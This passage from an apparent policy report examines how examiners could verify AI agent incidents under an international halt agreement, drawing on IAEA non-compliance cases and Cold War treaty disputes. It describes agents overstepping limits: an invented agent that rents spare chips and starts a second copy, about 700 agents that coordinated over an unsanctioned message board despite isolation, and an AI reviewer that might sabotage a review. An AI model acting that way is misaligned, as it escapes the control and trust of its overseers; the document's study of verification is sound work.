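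Sharing the model's parameters and training documents would harm the host state more than sharing any other evidence, because the parameters are the product itself and the training methods are what a rival developer would most like to copy. A host state could mislead examiners by leaving one stage of training out of the documents, and they would struggle to notice the gap unless a staff member told them.

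### Staff and whistleblowers

Witnesses can report things nobody wrote down, such as that a manager gave the order by telephone or that the team had complained that the model kept taking over spare machines. Testimony is probably the best way to establish that a person instructed the model to act as it did, and it can also show when a permission that exists only on paper was granted. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, includes whistleblower protection among the ways to check developers' claims.

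Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to detect forbidden AI research, and several would also work for investigating incidents. Inspectors could interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, and the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the witness from the inspectors, but it also means that host state officials are present. Scher also suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, asylum that extends to their families, and rewards. The model for the rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

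Scher designed these measures mainly to find secret projects, where one witness who has seen the building can be enough. An engineer who saw part of an agent incident may know what happened but not why. Rewards would also make the testimony easier to attack, since the host state could call any informant living under the complaining state's protection a paid defector. Scher also suggests signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions. These would be harder to buy or coerce, though a determined government could do it.

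### Foreign intelligence

The complaining state may have intercepted messages, satellite images or an informant. Scher notes that financial intelligence could reveal AI chip rentals, which is one way a foreign government might have learned of the nine-hour copy. A state can gather such evidence without the host state's cooperation. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with them.

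Intelligence is better at showing that something happened than at showing why. The complaining state can also choose which parts to share, and the rest of the world can't see what it left out. It has a good reason to share little, because the host state can learn from a quoted message which line to secure, and the complaining state then loses the source it would need for the next incident.

An accusation can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. In spring 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after working out that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays this account from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. One source called the report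 "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN didn't say what the ship was carrying, and the US command responsible for the region did not immediately comment.

Chinese state media gave more detail from the same CNN report. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. The analyst's report circulated within the military, and aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake.

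The intercepts may have been genuine, and if so, the error arose between the raw material and the finished report. Examiners who received only the report could not have found it. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had put the accusation to China, so it could not have corrected the mistake either. Feng quotes Tian Feng, a former head of an AI industry research institute, who recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. Under a halt agreement, that would mean asking the complaining state for the original material, or at least for something examiners could check independently, before anyone opened the host state's files.

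### Authenticating a log without revealing the model

If neither state trusts the other's documents, somebody has to establish that a log is genuine. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety, Chinese and Western researchers describe three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access, proof-based verification on mathematics, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment. The researchers caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

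After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They found that roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The agents used a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An examiner with a single agent's log could easily have missed the coordination.

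Three people can learn a great deal in under a week, but OpenAI let these three in, and all the organisations involved are American. Inspectors from a rival state would meet more resistance, and they would have to read the logs to judge them. Oversight alone therefore can't both authenticate a log and keep its contents private.

Cryptographic proofs can, up to a point, let examiners check a developer's records without seeing them. An article in Lawfare describes the basic technique, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and gives the other party a result it can check. The program might search a log for any request for more chips after the task had ended. In one form, called a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns only that a statement is true. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes that cryptography can already prove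 that something happened without revealing a model's weights (its parameters) or data. However, a developer that had doctored the log beforehand could still produce a valid proof about it.

Equipment can close that gap by locking in the record as events happen. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, capture what the chips are doing. The operator commits to the record before anyone knows which parts examiners will ask about. Examiners later draw random samples and check them in rooms with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the rooms if the technology matures. The records are detailed enough to identify each pass of data through a model and tie it to particular hardware at a particular time.

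For a disputed incident, the sequence might look like this:

1. Taps record the data centre's traffic, and the developer lodges a hash of each hour's record with an outside body.
2. After a complaint, examiners name the hours they want, and the developer produces those records in a sealed room.
3. The examiners recompute the hashes. If they match, nobody has altered the records since the developer lodged them.
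4. A computer in the room runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and reports only whether the outputs agree.

The infrastructure-based route, whether it ends in a sealed room or a proof, could therefore authenticate a log without revealing the model. The log would show what the agent received and did, but not instructions given by telephone. The route also works only where the equipment is installed, and an agent that leaves its developer's network, as the nine-hour copy did, moves to machines that may have no taps.

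Most of this technology was designed to check compliance with definite rules, rather than to judge whether an AI agent sought power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, though some would need major investment in equipment. Its most encouraging results concern rules for data centres, which give the equipment something definite to check. The claim "the agent rented no more chips after 6 p.m." is similarly definite, but examiners would have to break "the agent did not seek power" into smaller claims before they could check it.

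### Access that clears the host state can help its rival

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack or overtake the state that gave it. If no level of access gives enough assurance without too much exposure, the states won't reach an agreement, even when both would gain from one. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban had wanted a comprehensive treaty, but they worked around this problem by leaving out underground tests, which *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, calls "the very category that required intrusive verification".

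An agent incident makes the trade-off worse because the log of a break-in contains a working method of breaking in, perhaps against systems whose owners have not yet fixed the flaw. An innocent host state that handed over the log would give its rival a means of attack. States might also file complaints to get access, so an agreement would have to limit how much access a complaint could give. If a host state refused, outsiders could not tell from the refusal whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding evidence against itself.

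Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said after the ship incident that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. That seems right for a hotline or an exchange of warnings, but a disputed finding would be harder to settle without sharing such information, because the dispute may be about the core of the model.

One partial remedy is to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while the developer withholds everything else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by a company that works on verification, calls this structured transparency. Another is to have an AI system read the sensitive files and report only the relevant findings, as Scher proposes for research code. Both governments would then have to trust the AI reviewer, and Scher warns that someone might trick it, it might lack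 the skill, or it might sabotage the review. Sabotage would be a particular concern in a dispute over whether an AI agent was seeking power.

### What examiners of the nine-hour copy would ask for

The evidence in this case would disappear at different speeds. Cloud companies commonly wipe rented machines and pass them to the next customer, so traces of the second copy could be gone before the complaining state heard of the incident. The table lists the evidence examiners would want, starting with what is likely to disappear first.

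| Evidence | Holder | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rental records and any files left on the 64 chips' machines | Cloud company in the third country | Whether the agent extended the rental, started further copies or hid anything |
| Complete logs of both copies, including the scaffolding | Developer | How the agent found the credential, and whether the model or a script rented the chips |
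| The engineer's message and the system prompt, with proof of their dates | Developer | Whether "whatever is available" came first, and whether a standing rule limited it |
| Access records for the shared folder and the cloud account | Developer | Whether the other team had meant to share the credential |
| A sealed copy of the exact model and its settings | Developer | Whether the second copy gives up its chips when a re-run lets the job finish |
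| Separate interviews with the engineer and the team that owned the account | Staff, in the host state | What people at the company understood the agent to be allowed to do |
| Records of what training rewarded, especially speed | Developer | Whether the model had learned to grab capacity wherever it could |
| The original material behind the accusation | Complaining state | Whether the accusation describes this incident accurately |

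The cloud company's government, which has no part in the dispute, would have to agree to the first request. The host state could grant most of the other requests without revealing much more than one company's poor password handling. It would be most likely to refuse the request for training records, and without them examiners could not say much about the engineer's private suspicion.

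## How the IAEA finds a state in non-compliance

If the host state withheld the training records in the case of the nine-hour copy, someone would have to decide what the refusal meant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not turn civilian material into weapons, has faced similar questions since 1991. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections, known as safeguards. In *Proliferation Alert!*, Findlay (2015) counted eight states whose violations the agency's staff had reported to its governing board. By then, the agency had more experience with non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

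An IAEA finding of non-compliance is a breach finding. No treaty body has yet made anything like a trigger finding about an AI system, so the IAEA's record is a comparison rather than a direct precedent.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

Part of Article XII.C of the agency's 1957 statute sets out the procedure. Goldschmidt (2009), who used to run the agency's safeguards department, divides it into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*.

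1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to put it right.
5. The Board reports the case to all members of the agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

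Expert staff like the IAEA's are called a technical secretariat, and a body of member states that votes on their reports is called a political board. On paper, each step follows automatically because the statute requires it. Of these bodies, only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

An inspector who notices something odd usually tries to settle it on the spot with the plant's operator. If that fails, the safeguards department writes to the government to ask for explanations or more access, sometimes calling an extra inspection a "visit" to make it less sensitive. The Director General may then call in the ambassador or fly to the capital, and may brief the Board orally before reporting in writing. Findlay sees value in this quiet stage because the breach may be innocent or the staff may be mistaken. But the quiet stage also gives a guilty government time to prepare.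 Goldschmidt notes that Syria cleared and levelled a suspected site, and removed large containers from it, shortly after inspectors asked to see it.

Staff can disagree at this stage even when there is a numerical threshold. In North Korea, inspectors first found a gap of 60 grams between the nuclear material they measured and the amount the government had declared. The agency normally counts a gap as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 100 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because he suspected that there was more undeclared material and North Korea had been evasive. The staff debated this at length before agreeing.

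The last step, reporting the state to the Security Council, may lead to very little. After the Board reported North Korea in April 1993, the Council took more than a month to adopt a resolution. China objected to demanding compliance, so the Council only "called upon" North Korea to comply. It did not impose sanctions over the case until 2006, when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

### A word that nobody has defined

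The IAEA statute does not define non-compliance. The agency's glossary describes it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which is circular, and the standard safeguards agreement does not contain the word. The lack of a definition hardly mattered in the first three cases (Iraq, Romania and North Korea), because the Board broadly accepted that something serious had happened.

*IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how the United States pressed the agency's staff in 2003 to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, expecting that it would force a report to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a report yet. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, asked the agency's lawyers, who told him that he could choose whether to use the word and that "breach" meant the same thing. He wrote "breaches", and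 the Board did the same. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005.

Iran later argued that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it, because the inspectors had never concluded that it was in "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that the inspectors did not use the word about Libya either, even though Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme.

The dispute was really about the consequence attached to the word. Drafters of a halt agreement should probably expect the same, because governments would put heavy pressure on experts to avoid any phrase in their report that would automatically stop frontier training worldwide.

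Opinions differ on whether defining non-compliance would help. Goldschmidt wants the Board to treat every special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly rules that out. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, disagrees in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He fears that a majority unwilling to act could use a precise definition as an excuse, arguing that a dangerous case fell outside it. He wants the Board to treat past cases much as judges treat case law, but concedes that the Board doesn't explain its decisions, so members can disagree about what a past case decided.

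### Proving diversion or failing to rule it out

Diversion means using nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, above all for weapons. Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state without establishing diversion if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this wording to the negotiations over the standard agreement, which the agency published in 1972. The negotiators thought it unrealistic to expect inspectors to prove diversion. For the same reason, they had the agreement cover diversion to "purposes unknown", so inspectors who find material missing do not have to show where it went. Carlson argues that if a state has failed to declare material, the starting presumption is that the failure may be part of a diversion, and the state has to satisfy the agency that it is not.

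The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Carlson also thinks that the Board may conclude that material went to an unknown purpose only if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not, and that it cannot treat its own ignorance as proof.

Jenkins points out that "not able to verify" has two possible meanings. It can mean that the state made verification impossible by withholding cooperation, or that inspectors lack sufficient grounds to state that no diversion took place, however much help they received. Under the second meaning, a state could cooperate fully and still be unable to show that it diverted nothing.

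An international commission on non-proliferation argued in 2009 that the agency had been requiring more for a finding of non-compliance than its own agreements do. The commission wanted the IAEA to apply technical criteria consistently and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. Jenkins replies that the Board has sensibly asked whether the case threatens international peace and security. In the five findings he examined, members had acted on evidence, or even on grounds for suspicion, without demanding proof. Carlson and Jenkins agree that the Board should not require proof of diversion, but they disagree about how much freedom it should have when the evidence falls short of proof.

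### Six findings and one case without a finding

The table covers six findings of non-compliance and South Korea's undeclared experiments, which did not lead to a finding. Where several dates could count as the first suspicion, the last column shows which one the table uses.

| Case | Main evidence | The state's explanation | Board's vote | Time to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Inspectors found undeclared weapons-related work after the Gulf War | It had no weapons programme | 31 for, 1 against, 3 abstaining | About 3 months from the Security Council's order to disarm |
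| North Korea, April 1993 | Plutonium that did not match its declaration; satellite images of a suspected waste site; refusal of an inspection | The images were fake | 28 for, 2 against, 4 abstaining | About 10 months from the first inspection |
| Libya, March 2004 | Its own admission of a secret weapons programme | None | No vote needed | Under 3 months from the admission |
| Iran, September 2005 | An undeclared enrichment plant and undeclared uranium imports | It did not yet have to report the plant | 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstaining | About 3 years from the public allegations |
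| Syria, June 2011 | A bombed building that resembled a reactor; uranium particles; clearing of the site | The building was not nuclear, and Israeli missiles left the uranium | 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstaining | Nearly 4 years from the bombing |
| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium traces at undeclared sites | Its programme was peaceful, and saboteurs may have left the traces | 19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining | About 6 years |
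| South Korea, November 2004: no finding | Unreported uranium enrichment and plutonium separation | Scientists acted without the government's knowledge | No vote; a chairman's summary | About 5 months from the government's discovery |

The quickest findings came after a confession and a military defeat. Where a state could still contest the evidence, the Board took between ten months and six years. North Korea's case was the fastest of these, and the agency had strong physical evidence there. The agency's analysis showed that the plutonium had been in a reactor at a time that did not fit the government's account. The United States also gave the Board satellite images, the first time a member state had shared intelligence with it.

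A finding need not lead to punishment. Romania's new government asked for an inspection in 1992 after discovering that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The Board reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes". It did the same with Libya and praised its cooperation. Goldschmidt cites Libya's improved relations with the United States and France afterwards to show that a report does not necessarily bring sanctions. This gives governments a reason to confess. A halt agreement would have trouble copying this incentive, because if a finding automatically stops training, the state that confesses must stop along with everybody else.

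South Korea also came forward in 2004, telling the agency that scientists at a state research institute had carried out small experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. In his report, the Director General called the failure to declare them a matter of serious concern and described some early actions by South Korea that could be read as attempts at concealment. The Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known about them, and noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

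Goldschmidt calls this an unfortunate precedent. He thinks South Korea was plainly in non-compliance and that politics played a dominant part in the Board's decision. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse, and South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons. When Egypt's undeclared experiments came up in 2005, the Board again made no finding, probably with South Korea in mind. Jenkins believes that a finding would have been better for the system but that later events bear out the Board's judgement that South Korea posed no threat.

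The South Korean defence, that scientists acted without orders, helps a government accused of breaking a treaty. In an AI dispute, a host state that said its agent had acted without orders would be close to admitting that the trigger had been met, because the trigger is meant to catch conduct that no principal allowed.

### Iran from 2019 to 2026

The June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found at places in Iran where the government had declared no nuclear activity. Such traces can show that nuclear material was once present, but not necessarily who brought it or what for. In June 2024, about five years into the investigation, the Board censured Iran by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to FDD's *IAEA Members Vote to Censure Iran Over Nuclear Violations* (2024). FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

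On 12 June 2025 the Board went further and found Iran in non-compliance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it (Murphy 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). The Board based its finding on Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities, and did not find that Iran had diverted material. This is closer to the narrow meaning of "not able to verify", in which the state's fault is withholding help.

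Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The timing linked the finding to the war in the public debate that followed, though it does not show that the vote caused the attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which limited what inspectors could learn. It later allowed visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones.

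Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. By the agency's measure, this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

In June 2026 the Board told Iran to account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors in, but did not report it to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). On 1 September the agency reported that Iran still refused to engage and that it "could not verify the status" of the facilities it was unable to visit. Eight days later, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes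 resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The report came about fifteen months after the non-compliance finding it was based on, because the statute sets no deadline and the Board had to pass a separate resolution.

The September resolution also supported a diplomatic settlement and imposed no sanctions. Russia and China could veto new sanctions in the Security Council, although older UN sanctions had already returned in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described action by the Council as unlikely. Later that month, Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. After seven years of investigation and repeated resolutions demanding cooperation, the agency knew less about Iran's uranium than it had before the strikes of June 2025.

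### Iran's charge of bias

Iran says that the Board is punishing it for the consequences of being attacked. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November he argued that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, denied that Iran had been in non-compliance. He added, correctly, that roughly a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

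The order of events is the strongest reply to Iran's argument. The Board adopted the finding of non-compliance in June 2025, before any bomb fell, and the finding concerned uranium traces from years earlier. Iran's argument therefore cannot explain that finding, though it has more force against the later complaints about access. The American ambassador, speaking for the four sponsors, said that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

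Under the rules, unsafe sites do not automatically excuse a state from giving inspectors access. Carlson describes a clause that lets a state limit access for safety reasons if it and the agency promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. No state had invoked it by 2022. In his view, a state that makes no good-faith effort to find such an alternative is refusing to cooperate. Iran has also declined to provide updated reports on its nuclear material, though these would not require inspectors to enter a damaged building. Iran could answer that telling the agency where the uranium is might also reveal its location to a future attacker. That fear is hard to dismiss, because the sponsors included one of the countries that had bombed the sites.

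Iran's stronger evidence of bias comes from an older case. South Korea, an American ally, was not found in non-compliance over its undeclared enrichment, while the United States was pressing for such a finding against Iran. The cases differed, since South Korea volunteered the information and its experiments were tiny. Goldschmidt, who helped to investigate Iran, saw no sign of a policy of concealment in South Korea, but agrees that politics influenced the decision.

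States have also pressed the agency in opposing directions. In 1997 the American and British ambassadors told Hans Blix, then Director General, to "stick to the facts" because they feared his report would be too favourable to Iraq. France, Russia and China meanwhile wanted the agency to stop investigating Iraq's past. Findlay thinks these competing demands gave the staff room to write a balanced report.

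Moving the decision from the Board to the Director General would not necessarily remove politics. Jenkins recalls that before the 2005 vote on Iran, ElBaradei, then Director General, openly tried to prevent a finding of non-compliance. Jenkins believes ElBaradei would not have made the finding if the choice had been his, despite the strength of the inspectors' evidence.

Votes for a finding fell from 31 over Iraq to 28, then 22, then 17 over Syria, and some observers take this as evidence that the Board is becoming more political. Findlay accepts that the split between Western and non-aligned states explains much of the fall, but says the cases also became more technical and the evidence more ambiguous. The two explanations are hard to separate because the easiest case came first. The 2025 finding against Iran received 19 votes, more than the finding against Syria but well below the early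 findings. Eleven members abstained, which let them avoid endorsing either side's interpretation.

### What carries over to an AI incident

The agency can test a government's account because nuclear material is physical. Inspectors can weigh it, sample it and compare the results with a declared inventory, so they can find a mismatch without judging anyone's intent. An AI agent leaves no comparable material to measure. Logs that a developer lodged in advance would come closest, because examiners could at least check them for alterations. But even if examiners trusted the entire log from the nine-hour copy, they would still have to decide what "whatever is available" allowed.

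The IAEA can often reassure itself about a cooperative state. For 2007, for example, it concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Examiners could rarely, if ever, give the same assurance that an AI agent had not sought power, because no test yet exists that would support it. If a halt agreement adopted the "not able to verify" formula in its wide sense, nearly every serious incident would meet the trigger, including most of the harmless ones.

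The narrow sense looks more usable. In the invented case, the host state might hand over the logs, the sealed model and the training records, and the examiners might still be unable to tell whether the second copy would have shut itself down. That gap would not count against the host state unless it had withheld evidence, such as the training records.

Even this could backfire if the result were a general halt. A host state that was behind in the race could refuse access on purpose, to stop the leader's training along with its own. It would probably be safer to treat the refusal as a breach, penalize only the host state, and decide whether to trigger the halt based on whatever evidence remained.

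Winning a vote would also be harder, because a general halt would stop the voters' own developers. A third of the Board abstained over Iran even though voting against it would have done them little harm, so a halt could well get even fewer votes from a political board.

A better model for a trigger finding may be a report the agency made in September 1981, before it had ever found a state in non-compliance. The Director General told the Board that inspectors could no longer verify that nuclear fuel was staying in peaceful use at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Both plants had new supplies of fuel that the existing inspections did not cover adequately. He made clear that he was not reporting a breach. Both governments came under considerable political pressure and later accepted extra safeguards, after which the agency could verify the plants again. This shows that experts can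 announce a dangerous gap in what they know without accusing anyone. But extra inspection at two plants is much easier to accept than a halt.

The timetable is the part of the IAEA's procedure least suited to a halt agreement. The fastest finding in a case the state contested, North Korea's, took ten months. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage within hours or days, and a developer could train and release a new model while a board was still asking for more reports. A halt agreement that copied Article XII.C would need some way to restrain training during the investigation, because the IAEA's procedure has none. The Board can tell a state to take an "essential and urgent" step to allow verification, but if the state refuses, the Board itself can only withdraw technical help or suspend the state's rights as a member.

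## Compliance disputes between rival powers in arms control

When the United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of breaking arms treaties, they had no body like the IAEA's board to vote on the charge. They had to persuade each other, live with the disagreement or leave the treaty. A halt agreement between the United States and China could easily put them in the same position.

### Commissions with no judge and no vote

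The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that each superpower could build against the other's missiles. It also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could ask about anything that looked like a breach. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers, who met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. The commission had no neutral chair, and neither side could outvote the other. The side being questioned answered voluntarily, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. A government unhappy with an answer could ask again, take the matter to ministers, or withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice.

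In 1978 the Carter administration sent Congress an account of the commission's early cases. Several had ended well:

- In 1973 the United States noticed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile fields. If they were meant for missiles, they broke a 1972 freeze on launchers. Soviet officials said they were launch-control posts. The Americans kept asking and kept watching, and by 1977 they agreed.
- The United States complained that Soviet crews had used an air-defence radar to track missiles in flight, which could have broken the ABM Treaty. The activity soon stopped.
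- In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It promised to finish by 1 June, and did.
- The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during building work, which blocked the view from space. The United States said they kept the weather off, and eventually made them smaller.

In these cases, the accused government could fix the problem easily and without confessing to bad intent, and the other side could check the fix by satellite. However, the account came from an administration that wanted the Senate to support another arms treaty, and because the proceedings were secret, outsiders can't count the complaints that produced no result. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission an Orwellian memory hole for American concerns. Later treaties, including the 1987 Intermediate-Range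 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START, still set up similar commissions.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed radars that give early warning of a missile attack, but only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A large radar deep inland might instead guide interceptors during a battle, as part of the nationwide defence that the treaty forbade. The United States raised the matter in the commission that year and again in 1985, as Gertz (1985) reported in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*.

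Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radar projects at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. In 1987 they let American visitors tour the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* speculated that the tour was a way to acknowledge a mistake "without actually saying anything".

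By then, at least some officials in Moscow knew that the charge was correct. In a note dated 24 December 1986, which the National Security Archive has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that his government had given the Americans many explanations about monitoring space.

In August 1988 a meeting to review the treaty broke up over the radar. The United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It threatened to call the radar a "material breach", a legal step towards abandoning the treaty. At a separate Geneva meeting on the radar, the American delegation insisted that the talks were not an extension of the commission and that it would listen to Soviet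 proposals but not negotiate over them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. That October, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the station into an international centre for space research, Asia Times recounted, but the Americans refused.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately conceded to the US secretary of state that the radar was for early warning and said the Soviet Union would dismantle it. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" of the treaty and that the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition did not visibly begin until the following May (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

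*Krasnoyarsk* (2019), an Arms Control Wonk article by the arms control expert Michael Krepon, explains the Soviet choice of site using a book by two former Soviet experts who had taken part in the negotiations. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the inland site mainly because it was cheaper. The site that the treaty allowed, near Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. American hardliners were right that the radar broke the treaty, but as far as anyone now knows, they were wrong to see it as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

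The treaty's rule concerned where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the Americans could judge compliance from photographs without knowing the radar's purpose. If the treaty had forbidden only radars built for fighting a war, Soviet officials could have denied the charge truthfully. A trigger that covers any unauthorised gain of access has the same advantage over one that depends on the agent's goal.

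### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) examines the dispute for lessons about arms control compliance. Refugees from Laos, mostly from the Hmong minority, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some of them. American officials also had leaf samples on which a university laboratory reported finding the toxins. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 convention banning biological and toxin weapons.

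The Soviet Union denied the allegations. The convention had no inspectors, so the United Nations sent a group of experts, but they could not get into Laos or Cambodia. In 1982 the group reported that it could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

Microscopy showed that the yellow spots were mostly pollen, and in 1983 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, who worked outside both governments, proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate and can cover a wide area with yellow drops, often while flying too high to be seen from the ground. The researchers were caught in one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had already traced a similar yellow rain in Jiangsu province to bees in the 1970s.

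The other evidence weakened too. Government laboratories, including the US Army's, tested many more samples but could not confirm that they contained the toxins. American officials in Thailand re-interviewed some of the witnesses and often got different accounts. Documents that outsiders later obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act revealed many of these problems. Yet the Reagan administration put the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance in 1984 and was still repeating it in 1987, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987).

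Most scientists who have studied the samples now accept that the yellow spots were bee droppings. That does not explain every death or illness the refugees reported, and some refugees may have encountered riot-control agents or conventional weapons. A few researchers still defend the original charge, and the United States has never formally withdrawn it.

The American government's own files contained information that weakened its case, but nobody could make the government share it. A halt agreement could require a complaining state to hand over its negative results along with the incriminating ones, though examiners would struggle to know whether they had received everything.

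### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant underground at Kumchang-ri. Four years earlier, North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new power reactors, and a secret plant would have broken that deal. The main evidence was that the site was large, underground and unexplained.

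Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, offered a more innocent explanation in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He argued that North Korea put all sorts of things underground, as he had seen on his many visits. He attributed the press reports to deliberate leaks by members of the intelligence community who wanted to influence policy, and recommended an inspection before anyone drew conclusions. According to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks weapons programmes, North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to let the Americans in.

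The two governments had no standing commission to hear the case, so they bargained. In March 1999 North Korea dropped its demand for cash and agreed to an inspection. The United States offered a potato-farming project and continued to send large amounts of food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association. North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, through the World Food Programme and other organisations.

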